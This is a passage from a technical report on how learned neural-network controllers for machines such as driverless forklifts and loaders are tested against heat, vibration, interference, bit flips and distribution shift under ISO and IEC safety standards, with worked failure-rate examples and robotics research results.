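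Laboratories also interrupt or reduce the supply voltage, because a processor can freeze in an unintended state when the voltage drops. For the loader, the draft of ISO 19014-3 adds tests for excess voltage from a jump start or a faulty alternator, and for a battery connected backwards. It refers to ISO 13766 for radio fields, discharges and transients. That standard uses test methods from road vehicles because a loader has its own power supply.

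A laboratory can apply these methods to a whole loader or to the controller alone. In most of the world the law forbids testing large machines with strong radio fields in the open, according to ISO's *Earth-moving and building construction machinery* (2018), the part of ISO 13766 on functional safety. Manufacturers therefore often test the controller alone in a shielded room. They then have to work out how a corrupted signal from the controller would affect the machine, and whether it could cause, for example, a loss of braking or steering.

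### What counts as a pass

Laboratories grade test results for ordinary equipment by how well the device recovers. AMETEK CTS's *Test results*, from a manual for test equipment, lists four outcomes: normal performance, a temporary loss of performance that ends by itself, a temporary loss that an operator has to correct, and a permanent loss.

The draft of ISO 19014-3 has similar classes, from A to E. In class A, every function works as designed during and after the test. In class B, some functions may drift out of tolerance during the test. In class C, functions may fail during the test but must recover by themselves. In class D they recover only after a reset, and in class E only after a repair. The loader's controller must reach class A in the vibration, shock and electromagnetic tests, and in the temperature and humidity tests whenever it is running. Class C is enough for dust, excess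 voltage and voltage drops, and class D for a reversed battery.

Class C means that the controller recovers, which is not enough to make a machine safe. A controller that steered the loader hard left for one second during a voltage drop and then resumed normal service would be in class C, even though the loader might have hit somebody. The manufacturer still has to show under section 1.2.1 of the Machinery Regulation that whatever the controller does in that second is harmless.

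Electromagnetic standards judge safety functions by a criterion based directly on safety. Under the functional-safety part of ISO 13766, the machine must either keep the function working as the manufacturer intended or switch to a defined safe state. ISO uses the same criterion in a final draft standard for farm machinery. IEC's *Electromagnetic compatibility (EMC)* (2014), a general standard for safety-related industrial equipment, calls the corresponding criterion "defined state", or DS. On the ISO wording, a forklift controller that crashes during a static discharge can pass if the crash cuts power to the brake magnets and the brakes close. A controller that keeps running but briefly stops responding to its scanner fails, even if it recovers quickly enough that the lapse would not count as serious in an ordinary test.

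This criterion supports the lenient reading of "withstand", under which a safe stop is enough. The support is only indirect, because a standards committee cannot decide what a regulation means. The draft of ISO 19014-3 is also stricter. It requires class A in the electromagnetic tests as well as compliance with ISO 13766, and these requirements are consistent only if a planned switch to the safe state counts as working "as designed". Under the draft, the controller is clearly expected to keep working through vibration and shock, which makes sense because a loader is exposed to them all day.

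IEC warns that fail-safe reactions are a nuisance and may even raise the risk if they occur too often. This could happen if a manufacturer tried to pass every test by making the controller stop at the slightest disturbance.

### From passed tests to a performance level

A passed test shows that one or a few specimens survived a particular set of disturbances, but it gives no failure rate. IEC wrote in 2008 that no practically provable relationship exists between a test level and the probability of failure in use, so engineers cannot meet a lower failure-rate target simply by raising the voltage in the surge test. ISO 13849-1, the standard that grades safety functions by performance level, therefore requires two kinds of evidence. DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e*, a guide from the German accident insurers, lists architecture, component reliability, diagnostics and common causes of failure as aspects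 that engineers can quantify, and software, systematic failures and environmental conditions as aspects they can only judge.

The numbers give an average hourly rate of dangerous failures, which are failures that leave the safety function unable to protect people. The right-hand column of the table applies each range to an imaginary fleet of 1,000 forklifts, each running 5,000 hours a year.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Dangerous failures a year in the fleet |
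|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 50 to 500 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 15 to 50 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 to 15 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 to 5 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.05 to 0.5 |

Most dangerous failures do not injure anybody, because a person also has to step into the truck's path before somebody notices the fault.

ZVEI's *Sicherheit von Maschinen*, a guide from the German electrical industry, describes IEC 62061 as the other main standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 3. SIL 1 covers the same failure rates as performance levels b and c, SIL 2 the same as d, and SIL 3 the same as e. Like the other standard, IEC 62061 requires evidence on both hardware and systematic failures, so the choice between them makes little difference to a learned controller.

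A rough calculation shows how the numerical aspects combine. Suppose a single braking channel, from scanner to brake, fails dangerously once in 30 years on average. That is 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, which is only level b. The manufacturer adds a second, identical channel and a check that immediately detects 90% of dangerous faults and stops the truck. Each channel now fails unnoticed at a rate of 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The truck loses its protection only if one channel has failed unnoticed and the other then fails as well. Averaged over the 20-year service life that DGUV gives as the usual assumption, the rate of such double failures is

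3.8 × 10⁻⁶ × 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ × 175,200 hours ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

The manufacturer must also allow for events that disable both channels at once. If these make up 2% of each channel's failures, they add about 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, bringing the total to 3.3 × 10⁻⁷, which is level d. If they make up 20%, the total rises to just over 10⁻⁶ and the design drops to level c, even with equally reliable components.

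Heat, vibration and interference can act on both channels at the same time. A radio field that blinds one scanner will probably blind an identical one beside it. The environmental tests help to justify the assumption that one cause will rarely make both channels fail, even though the formula doesn't use their results.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a draft of the companion standard ISO 13849-2, makes resistance to environmental conditions a basic safety principle, which applies to every architecture in the standard. It also cautions against putting both channels on one chip, a design that needs special measures because a single fault could disable both the safety function and the check on it. This directly affects learned controllers, since many neural network processors combine the accelerator, the ordinary computing cores and their memory on one chip.

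### How a disturbance changes a network's numbers

A neural network consists mostly of stored numbers, so the main concern is a disturbance that changes a number without stopping the processor. A burst on the supply line can briefly lower the voltage, delaying a signal so that a circuit stores an old value instead of the new one. An alpha particle from the chip's packaging, or a neutron produced by cosmic rays, can disturb the charge in a memory cell and turn a 0 into a 1. Engineers call this a soft error because the hardware remains intact. According to the draft of ISO 13849-2, radiation is the main cause, and in chips with large, dense memories soft errors can be more frequent than permanent faults. The tests in the IEC 61000-4 series do not include particle radiation, so the manufacturer has to account for it separately.

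The effect of one flipped bit depends on how the controller stores its numbers. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, one bit gives the sign, eight bits give an exponent *e* and 23 bits give a fraction *f*. The value is

± (1 + *f*) × 2^(*e* − 127).

A weight of 0.5 is stored with a fraction of zero and an exponent of 126, or 01111110 in binary. If the first of these eight bits flips, the exponent becomes 11111110, or 254, and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Each of the other 31 possible flips leaves the weight between −0.5 and 1. The first exponent bit is 0 in every weight with an absolute value below 2, which includes nearly all weights in most networks, so flipping that bit can make almost any weight enormous.

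A bit flip can do less damage to an 8-bit integer weight, which has 256 possible values, from −128 to 127. A single flip moves the weight by at most 128 steps, so if one step stands for 0.01, the weight changes by at most 1.28. That may still matter, but it cannot overwhelm the rest of the network. But the network also uses scale factors to convert steps into real quantities. These are often floating-point numbers, and a flip in the wrong bit of one can distort a whole layer.

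Suppose the weight of 1.7 × 10³⁸ belongs to the forklift's pedestrian detector. The network multiplies it by an input, and within a layer or two the sums exceed the largest number the format can represent. The processor then records infinity. If it later subtracts infinity from infinity, it records "not a number", a special value for undefined results. Under the usual rules of computer arithmetic, every less-than or greater-than comparison with this value is false. A program that brakes only if the estimated distance is less than two metres will therefore not brake when the estimate is "not a number". An engineer can avoid this failure by making the forklift continue only if the distance is at least two metres and brake in every other case.

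The effect also depends on where the flip occurs. A wrong intermediate result affects only one image. If the controller processes ten images a second, the error lasts a tenth of a second, during which a truck moving at 2 m/s travels 20 centimetres. A wrong weight stays in memory and affects every image until the controller reloads the network.

### How often would this happen?

The draft of ISO 13849-2 contains a worked example for a conventional controller. Its microcontroller has 2 gigabytes of memory, but the safety software occupies only about 1 megabyte. The chip's data sheet gives a soft-error rate of 100 FIT per megabyte, where one FIT is one failure in a billion hours. Assuming half of these errors are dangerous, the dangerous failure rate is 50 FIT, or 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. This equals one dangerous failure in 2,283 years, which the draft treats as very small compared with permanent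 faults.

The result changes if the safety function depends on a network. A modest network with 10 million 32-bit weights occupies 40 megabytes. At the same rate, and with the same assumption about dangerous errors, it would have 2,000 FIT, or 2 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. Soft errors alone would then limit the detector to level c. Storing the weights as 8-bit integers would reduce the rate to 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, because there would be a quarter as many bits.

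Both figures are probably too high, because most flips in a network do little harm. If only flips in the top exponent bit were dangerous, one flip in 32 would matter, and the rate for the 32-bit network would fall from 2,000 to 125 FIT. The chip data add even more uncertainty. If the chip's maker publishes no soft-error rate, the draft permits a generic figure of 1,000 FIT per megabit as a last resort, which is 80 times the rate in the example. With that figure and the original assumption, the 32-bit network would not even reach level a.

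In fault injection, researchers deliberately flip bits and observe what changes. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) reports such tests on 19 image-classification networks. Most had at least one weight in which a single flip destroyed more than 90% of the network's accuracy. The paper estimates that in 40 to 50% of the weights, a single flip could reduce accuracy by more than 10%. The share may be close to half because many networks set negative intermediate results to zero, which often removes the effect of a weight that becomes hugely negative but not of one that becomes hugely positive.

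These results do not translate directly into a failure rate for a controller. The researchers chose the most damaging bits, as an attacker would, while radiation strikes at random. They also measured accuracy on separate classifications, whereas in a closed loop the effect of an error also depends on how long it lasts. A small steering error that persists can push a truck into a rack, while a large one that lasts for a single image may have no visible effect.

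Radiation-beam experiments produce faults more naturally. Researchers place a working processor in a beam of neutrons far more intense than the natural background and count the errors. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Increasing the Reliability of Convolutional Neural Networks on GPUs*, tested object-detection networks on three generations of graphics processors. A single fault often spread to many parallel calculations because they share much of the processor's circuitry. Error-correcting memory greatly reduced the number of wrong outputs but not the number of critical ones, which could affect safety. This is a problem for any manufacturer that relies on protected memory alone. Both experiments used older networks and chips, so the general pattern is more likely to hold for a new controller than the exact error rates.

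### Correcting, limiting and duplicating

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each group of data bits, typically eight for every 64, which let the memory controller correct one flipped bit in the group and detect two. The controller can't correct two flips in the same group, so the system should regularly read through the whole memory and repair single errors before a second one occurs, a process called scrubbing. The draft of ISO 13849-2 describes this as effective. It rules out ordinary memory tests for detecting soft errors, because those tests write and read back patterns to find damaged cells, and a soft error flips a bit without damaging the cell.

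If a network's weights are frozen, the controller can also regularly calculate a checksum over them and compare it with the value from the factory. If the two differ, the controller can reload the weights from flash memory, which is usually less susceptible to soft errors. A controller that keeps learning has no fixed reference value, so it would need a new checksum after every legitimate update.

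None of this protects the calculations themselves, which may explain the result with the neutron beam, but a range limit does. The engineer records the largest and smallest values that each layer produces on ordinary data and programs the controller to replace any value outside that range with the nearest limit. If a layer's outputs normally stay below 12, a value of 10³⁷ becomes 12. The network may still steer slightly wrong, but the error can no longer overwhelm the other values. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2021), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, tried this on eight networks, including two that predict steering angles. The limits made the networks between 3 and 50 times more resilient to injected faults, without a loss of accuracy. A range limit does not catch a weight that changes from 0.5 to −0.5, because the results usually remain within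 their normal range.

Duplication also detects small errors. Two processors run the same network on the same images, and the truck stops if their outputs differ. The draft of ISO 13849-2 notes that the processors can be identical when the aim is to detect soft errors, because a particle strikes one chip and not the other. Running the network twice on a single processor is cheaper and detects an error in one of the calculations, but it does not detect a corrupted weight, because both runs would use the same wrong number and produce the same output.

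These remedies seem to make random hardware errors in a network manageable. Engineers developed most of them for conventional computers, and they can put the remaining failure rate into the same formula they use for a relay. The main drawback is the extra hardware and computing time required.

### When a hot processor runs late

A correct command that arrives too late can be as dangerous as a wrong one. Many processors lower their clock speed to avoid overheating. Relays don't slow down in this way, and a simple safety program usually needs so little computing power that the slowdown hardly matters. A neural network often uses most of the processor's capacity, so the same slowdown can delay its commands.

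Suppose a forklift's camera delivers an image every 100 milliseconds and the network needs 60 milliseconds to process it. In hot weather, the processor halves its clock speed and the network needs 120 milliseconds. If the images wait in a queue, the delay grows. After ten seconds, the camera has delivered 100 images, but the network has processed only 83 and is reacting to a scene that is 1.7 seconds old. At 2 m/s, the forklift has travelled more than three metres since that image was taken. Every calculation is correct, so neither error-correcting memory nor a comparison between two equally hot processors reveals the problem.

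The controller can discard old images to keep the delay short, and it can label each command with the time its image was captured. A watchdog, which is an independent timer, can apply the brakes if no new command arrives within, say, 150 milliseconds. When calculating the stopping distance, the manufacturer also has to include how far the machine travels during the longest permitted delay.

A temperature test detects this fault only if the laboratory runs the network at full load and measures its response time. Korsah and colleagues recommended something similar for nuclear plants in 1998. They argued that because digital systems work in sequence, a brief upset in one part can degrade the performance of the whole, so a test should cover the system's response over time under stress. A laboratory that checks only whether the device still responds at 70 °C could miss a delay of a second or more.

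### What a pass leaves open about the network's decisions

Before running any of these tests on a learned controller, the laboratory has to decide what input to give the network. A shielded test room is lined with foam absorber and has no pedestrians, racks or pallets for a camera to record. The network could report an empty aisle throughout the test, and the laboratory would not learn whether interference had impaired the network's ability to detect people.

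The practical way to test the controller is to play recorded images into it. The laboratory runs the recording under normal conditions and saves every output, then runs it again during the heat, vibration or interference and compares the outputs. If the weights are frozen and the arithmetic is carefully programmed, the outputs should match exactly, so the comparison is a sensitive test for flipped bits and late results. The recording bypasses the camera, so the camera needs a separate test with a real target in front of it.

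If the outputs match, the controller makes the same decisions at 70 °C as at 20 °C, but those decisions may still be wrong. If the network overlooks a crouching worker in the recording, it will overlook the same worker in every run, and the laboratory will record a pass. This is less of a problem for a conventional controller, because engineers can check its written rule separately. Duplicating the network does not help, because both copies have the same weights and make the same errors, so nearly 100% of these failures have a common cause.

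The draft of ISO 13849-2 also lists a principle, "No undefined states", that is hard for learned controllers to meet. Under this principle, designers should build control systems whose outputs they can predict under all expected operating conditions. It applies to all but the simplest architecture in the standard, unless the designer can justify an exception. For a programmed controller, these conditions are ranges of temperature, voltage and input signals. For a network that reads camera images, they also include every scene the camera might capture, and a laboratory cannot reproduce all of those scenes in a climate chamber.

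The draft of ISO 13849-2 expressly excludes the part of point (a) on external influences from the legal requirements it covers, so following it could give a presumption of conformity only for operating stresses. The draft of ISO 19014-3 lists section 1.2.1 without any exclusion, but the presumption extends only as far as the standard's scope, which is the environmental testing of electrical and electronic components. If a loader controller passed the vibration and heat tests, the presumption would cover the loader's circuit boards, connectors and seals. The manufacturer would still have to show by other means that the network steers safely through dust and low sun.

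## How do learned controllers cope with physical conditions they were not trained for?

Learned controllers usually cope well with conditions that their designers varied during training, and often with somewhat harsher versions of them. Their performance can collapse when a condition that stayed fixed during training changes. Conventional controllers have limits too, but engineers can calculate the limits of a simple one before the machine leaves the factory.

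### Calculating a stability margin

Suppose the driverless forklift drifts sideways from its planned line and the controller steers it back. Let x be the deviation now and x′ the deviation one step later:

x′ = ax + bu + w

Here u is the steering command, b is how strongly the truck responds to it, and w is a disturbance, such as a bump, that never exceeds W in either direction. The number a describes what happens without steering. If a = 1.1, the deviation grows by 10% at every step. The engineer chooses the rule u = −kx, which steers back in proportion to the deviation, so that

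x′ = (a − bk)x + w.

With b = 1 and k = 0.6, the factor a − bk is 0.5. Each step halves the old deviation and adds at most W, so a truck that starts on its line is never more than W + W/2 + W/4 + … = 2W away from it. In general, the limit is W / (1 − |a − bk|) if the factor lies between −1 and 1.

If the steering actuator wears and b falls to 0.6, the factor rises to 0.74 and the limit to about 3.8W. The truck can wander almost twice as far but stays under control. Once b falls to about 0.17, the factor reaches 1 and the deviation no longer has a limit, because a steady push adds W at every step and nothing removes it. The actuator can lose about five-sixths of its strength before control fails, and this distance between normal operation and failure is called a stability margin. Control also fails if b rises above 3.5, because the truck overcorrects and swings ever wider.

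The result depends on the equation being correct, and describing a real forklift takes more than one equation. The manufacturer can still compare the margin directly with the wear and loads on its list of stresses.

### Why training does not provide a margin

A neural network replaces the rule −0.6x with a function fitted to examples. Suppose the deviation stayed between −1 and 1 during training, and the network learned the rule perfectly in that range. The network had no examples outside that range, and its command there happens to stay at 0.6 in size however far the truck strays.

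With a new actuator and disturbances of up to 0.3, the deviation never exceeds 0.6, so the network and the written rule behave identically. With the worn actuator, the written rule keeps the deviation below 1.2, but the network can lose control. At a deviation of 1, the network's command removes only 0.36 per step, while the drift and the disturbance can together add 0.4, and from there the deviation keeps growing. Unlike a steering motor's maximum force, the point where the network's output levels off is not listed in any data sheet, and no test with a new actuator would reveal it.

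A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a controller was trained on and those in which it is used. In this example, wear changed how the truck moved, and the truck then reached positions the training data did not cover.

### How small errors compound

The problem is worst for networks that learn by imitation, copying a skilled driver's recorded commands. A skilled driver rarely strays off course, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. When the network makes a small mistake, the truck moves to a position where the next command is likely to be worse. If each step enlarges the error by 10%, the error is 117 times as large after 50 steps, which take five seconds at ten commands a second.

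A controller trained to imitate an expert can make growing errors even on a stable machine, in which disturbances fade by themselves. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed stable systems with smooth, predictable experts and proved that the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the length of the task, relative to its error on the training data. The proof relies on pairs of systems that the learner cannot distinguish using the recordings. A network that copies the expert closely will destabilise one of the two, even though both would have stayed stable with no commands.

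The proof concerns worst cases, so it does not imply that every imitator fails. Plain copying works if the recordings cover a wide enough range of situations, which is a reason to record drivers recovering from deliberate disturbances. Another remedy is action chunking, in which the network plans several commands at once and the machine carries them out in sequence. In simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, this greatly reduced the accumulated error. But as *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains, the commands within a chunk run open loop, meaning they do not respond to new sensor readings. A forklift moving at 2 m/s that carried out eight commands in this way would travel 1.6 metres before reacting to a pedestrian.

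Simchowitz and colleagues showed that if the dynamics are unstable, as in the one-axis example without steering, no method that learns from recordings alone can avoid exponential errors in the worst case. This result does not apply to a controller trained by acting in a simulator, because its training includes the consequences of its own mistakes. Its performance on the real machine then depends on how closely the simulator resembles that machine.

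### Varying the simulator during training

Domain randomisation prepares a controller for differences between the simulator and reality. The engineer sets a range for each uncertain property, such as mass, friction or delay. At the start of every simulated run, the computer draws a value from each range. The controller then operates the simulated machine, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to improve its score. The objective, as *Physical AI* (2026) formulates it, is

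max over θ of E[J(θ, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p,

where θ stands for the network's weights, ξ for the simulator settings, p for the distribution from which the computer draws them, and J for the expected score with those settings. E denotes the average over all draws.

Training in randomized simulations became popular in 2017. That year, according to the review *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a detector trained only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube, using randomization ranges that widened automatically as the controller improved.

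In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested the limits of the method on a 100-kilogram humanoid robot. They varied friction and the mass of the robot's parts between 60% and 140% of normal, along with motor strength, delays and several other properties. Training used almost a billion simulated samples. The real robot then followed speed commands on an uneven, slippery laboratory floor without further training. When the researchers widened the ranges by 10% in simulation, the success rate fell only from 94.1% to 89.5%.

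The controllers coped far worse with new kinds of change. Training had not varied the springiness of the joints. When the researchers added springs to the simulated joints and told the robot to walk at 0.8 m/s, two of the three trained versions collapsed and the third made no progress. In a real-world test on a gym mat six centimetres thick, every version fell.

A simulator can vary only the properties it contains, so Cha and colleagues also tried a more general disturbance. In each run, a small neural network with random weights added forces to the joints depending on the robot's posture and movement. These forces can imitate effects for which the simulator has no setting. All versions trained this way crossed the mat, and with the simulated springs they still walked at 0.36 m/s. In the test with wider ranges, their success rate fell only from 99.7% to 98.4%, but the number of failures,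 which is more informative for a safety assessment, rose from 6 to 33 in 2,048 runs.

An engineer also cannot simply randomise everything. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) cites a bound on the performance lost between simulator and reality that grows with N³ log N, where N is the number of candidate simulators. Doubling the number of candidates makes this bound more than eight times as large. The paper instead proposes fitting the randomisation ranges to data from the real machine, which a forklift manufacturer could collect from trucks already in use.

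### Training against an adversary

Because domain randomisation maximises an average, training may favour a controller that performs very well in most runs and falls in a few. Robust reinforcement learning prepares for the worst case instead. A second network, the adversary, chooses disturbances within set limits, and the objective becomes

max over θ, min over φ of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where φ stands for the adversary's weights, r for the reward at each step, and γ for a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The engineer first trains the adversary to lower the controller's reward, then trains the controller to withstand the adversary, and repeats the cycle.

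The one-axis example shows how this changes the solution. Suppose b can lie anywhere between 0.5 and 2. If the engineer considers only b = 1, the best choice is k = 1.1, which makes the factor zero and keeps the deviation within W. An adversary would then choose b = 2, which makes the factor −1.1, and the truck swings out of control. The best choice for the worst case is k = 0.88, which keeps the deviation within about 2.9W for every permitted b but raises the limit from W to 1.3W when b = 1.

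Adversarial testing can reveal weaknesses that random disturbances do not. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) simulated a four-legged robot with a simple learned controller. Four standard types of push test caused no falls in 1,000 trials. A network that learned when and in which direction to push, using forces in the same range, toppled the robot every time.

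Shi and colleagues then attacked a controller that had helped a team win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robot competition in caves and tunnels. The adversary could alter the speed commands and add errors of up to 3° to the robot's estimate of its own tilt. Even without an adversary, the robot's estimation errors came close to 3° on a flat indoor floor. The attack made the real robot lose its balance on flat ground, but it failed when the errors were limited to 2°. Each error was plausible on its own, but the sequence of errors was dangerous. They then retrained the controller with an adversary present in 5% of the simulated runs. A newly trained adversary could not make the robot fall under the retrained controller, even with errors of 5°.

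The adversary's goal also mattered. With the standard min-max objective, the adversary lowered the robot's reward by making it walk badly, but the robot never fell. Shi and colleagues made it fall only when they rewarded the adversary for falls. A manufacturer faces the same choice of goal, because point (a) of section 1.2.1 concerns hazardous situations, not poor performance. Training the forklift's controller against an adversary that only makes the forklift late would do little to help it avoid pedestrians.

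Random errors in the commands can also cause a controller trained without an adversary to fail. In *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025), such a controller succeeded in only 12% of trials at the highest noise level, and adversarial training significantly improved the success rate.

### Adapting during operation

A controller can measure the condition while the machine is running and adjust to it, instead of using one fixed response for every condition. In the one-axis example, it can estimate b by averaging (x′ − ax)/u over many recent steps, then set k to 0.6 divided by that estimate. If wear reduces b to 0.6, k rises to 1, the factor returns to 0.5, and the deviation stays within 2W again.

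Here the estimate changes but the rule for calculating k stays fixed. The equivalent in a neural network is to freeze the weights and supply the estimate as an extra input. The engineer can test the rule for every possible estimate, and can restrict the estimate to a safe range. The restriction is necessary because if a faulty sensor made the estimate 0.2 while b was still 1, k would rise to 3 and the truck would swing out of control.

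*ADAPT* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a Unitree G1 humanoid. Fifty times a second, a program compares the robot's movement with what the laws of mechanics predict from the motor commands, and attributes the difference to outside forces. The walking network receives this estimate as an input. In training, the researchers pulled the simulated robot's torso with up to 40 newtons. When they pulled with 60 newtons, the robot still kept its speed and direction better than it did with a network that lacked the estimate. They also hung 4 kilograms on one hand of the real robot, a load outside the training distribution. Without the estimate, the robot leaned towards the weight and drifted sideways, but with it the robot tilted its torso the other way and walked straighter.

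The weakness of this approach is delay. With the settings Lyu and colleagues report, the estimate takes about a third of a second to reflect 63% of a sudden change, and a smoothing filter adds to that. A short push may be over before the controller has measured it. The delay does not matter for a worn actuator or a heavy pallet, because these change the machine slowly.

Other methods change the controller itself. In *Fast Non-Episodic Adaptive Tuning of Robot Controllers with Online Policy Optimization* (2025), a program continuously retuned the settings of a 39-gram drone while it flew through changing wind or carried a 23-gram weight. *Real-Time Disturbance-Aware Koopman Model Predictive Control for Quadrotors in Spatially Varying Winds* (2026) describes a more cautious procedure, in which a drone learned corrections to its physical model while hovering in a 5 m/s airflow and checked each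 new version before using it.

Changing the weights or the model can deal with effects that no single estimate describes. But earlier test results then no longer describe the controller in use, and the legal limits on learning after sale apply most directly to this approach. For most stresses on a forklift, such as load, tyre wear and floor friction, it seems better to freeze the weights and estimate the quantities that change, because engineers already know which few these will be.

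### Where learned controllers beat conventional ones

Conventional controllers also fail outside the conditions their designers assumed. Model predictive control, for example, uses a physical model to calculate the best sequence of commands at every step, so it performs worse when the model is wrong. Shi and colleagues toppled a simulated robot that used model predictive control, using the same method they had applied to learned controllers.

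Wind is hard to model because the airflow around a small drone is difficult to predict. *GustPilot* (2026) cites earlier research in which a learned controller that adapted to disturbances followed complex paths in unsteady wind better than nonlinear controllers and model predictive control. According to *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026), learned control has the greatest advantage when the conventional model omits an important effect. In *Dynamics-Invariant Quadrotor Control using Scale-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a learned controller with an adaptation module handled winds of 10 m/s, five times the strongest wind in its training.

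Walking robots have made similar progress. In *Booster Gym* (2025), a real humanoid regained its balance within a few steps after researchers dropped a 10-kilogram weight on it from one metre away. It also walked on a 10° slope without sensing the terrain. In *ADP* (2026), a humanoid recovered in about 1 to 1.5 seconds from a push that changed its sideways speed by 3 m/s.

These results show that a learned controller need not be more fragile than a programmed one. They are weaker evidence about industrial machinery, where a conventional model of a forklift on a flat floor, for example, is already quite accurate. Engineers can also combine learned and conventional controllers. The drone in *GustPilot* used a learned network to choose its speed and a conventional controller to counteract gusts. After training with one gate and one fan, it flew through several gates with air blowing from several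 directions.

### Changed lighting, camera positions and layouts

The disturbances discussed so far have been forces, loads and errors in a few measurements. When a controller relies on cameras, conditions can differ from training in many more ways. Researchers have studied these differences most closely in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

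*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) altered a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks in seven ways and tested ten models on them. The table gives the percentage of tasks that four of the models completed.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Lighting changed | Layout changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 31.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
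| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 34.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 77.1 |

The three models that completed more than 94% of the unchanged tasks had greatly different success rates once the camera moved, so scores on the unchanged tasks were a poor guide to robustness. Several models had little trouble with extra objects on the table but struggled when the target object was moved. Fei and colleagues concluded that the models had partly memorised where objects usually were.

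Much of the resistance to changed lighting comes from a second camera on the robot's wrist. When the researchers blacked out the main camera, three models with a wrist camera still completed 43% to 67% of the tasks. A second sensor in a different position may likewise help a forklift cope with low sun more than further training would.

Newer models score higher on LIBERO-Plus. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) reports overall scores of 85.7% for π0.5, the successor to π0, and 83.9% for VLANeXt. Some of this progress may be specific to the benchmark, since VLANeXt's developers used LIBERO-Plus scores to choose its design. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), which uses a different set of disturbances, the scores of four other recent models fell from 94–95.5% to 50–60%. Severity also matters, as the model in *Leap-VLA* (2026) completed 80.4% of the mildest LIBERO-Plus variants but only 53.3% of the hardest.

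Tests on real robots confirm that small physical changes can make learned controllers fail much more often. In *VLA-REPLICA*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) moved a robot arm's wrist camera two centimetres to the left. The success rate of the model π0.5 fell from 100% to 40% at folding a towel and from 47% to zero at putting blocks into a box. Switching off the lights around the workspace reduced its towel-folding success rate to 73%. The success rate of ACT, a smaller model trained only on recordings of these tasks, fell from 60% to 7% in the dimmer light. Each figure comes from only 15 trials, but most of these drops are too large to be due to chance.

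After eight hours of vibration testing on a shaker table, a forklift's camera may have no electronic fault for the laboratory to find, even though its bracket has slipped by two centimetres. The network would then receive images from a position that was not in its training data. A manufacturer should therefore measure the camera's position before and after the test, and train the network on images from positions that vary by more than the bracket can move.

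Training with more varied data helps. Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *RoboSnap*, trained π0.5 for ten tasks on a real robot, first with recordings from real robots alone and then with a mixture of 40% simulated data. They ran 30 trials of each task. The table gives the average success rate in percent.

| Change to the surroundings | Real recordings only | With simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 41.7 |
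| Camera moved | 13.3 | 31.7 |
| Arm starts elsewhere | 5.7 | 23.3 |
| Objects moved by up to 10 cm | 16.7 | 33.0 |
| Lighting changed | 26.3 | 37.3 |

The choice of which conditions to vary in training matters as much as how much engineers vary them. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), varying the camera position and table height improved real-world performance most. Varying only the background or lighting helped less, but combining these changes with varied camera position and table height improved it further.

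None of these percentages measures safety. The benchmark counts an arm that stops short of the towel and an arm that knocks a heavy box off the table as the same kind of failure, although the first endangers nobody and may well have withstood the change in the legal sense. *Is Success All You Need?* also points out that a robot can complete its task while moving noticeably worse than before. A forklift, for example, could deliver every pallet in low sun and still pass closer to people than it should. A manufacturer that uses such tests as evidence would have to record distances, speeds and contact forces as well as completed tasks.

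### What robustness costs

A controller designed for many conditions may perform worse in the usual one. With k = 0.88 in the one-axis example, the truck strays 28% further in normal operation than with the best setting for b = 1. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) describes the same effect: more randomisation made the learned driver more robust but too cautious to use the car's full performance. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) adds that implausible combinations of settings can teach a controller the wrong behaviour. It recommends measuring the machine accurately first and randomising only what remains uncertain.

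However, hardening a controller often reduces its ordinary performance only slightly. When Shi and colleagues hardened their walking controller, its average error in following speed commands changed by less than 0.01 m/s on every terrain they tested. The humanoid that Cha and colleagues trained with random joint forces followed commands on the ordinary floor about as well as the others. These controllers probably had some performance to spare, unlike one driving a racing car at the limit of its grip.

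For a forklift, losing a few per cent of speed is usually worthwhile if it means fewer dangerous failures. But a truck so cautious that it brakes for shadows creates new risks by stopping often.

### Do the failures disappear or only move?

Retraining can remove some failures. The retrained four-legged robot withstood larger errors than those that had toppled it, and a new search found no way to topple it within the permitted limits. Simulated data raised π0.5's success rate under every change that Zhang and colleagues tried.

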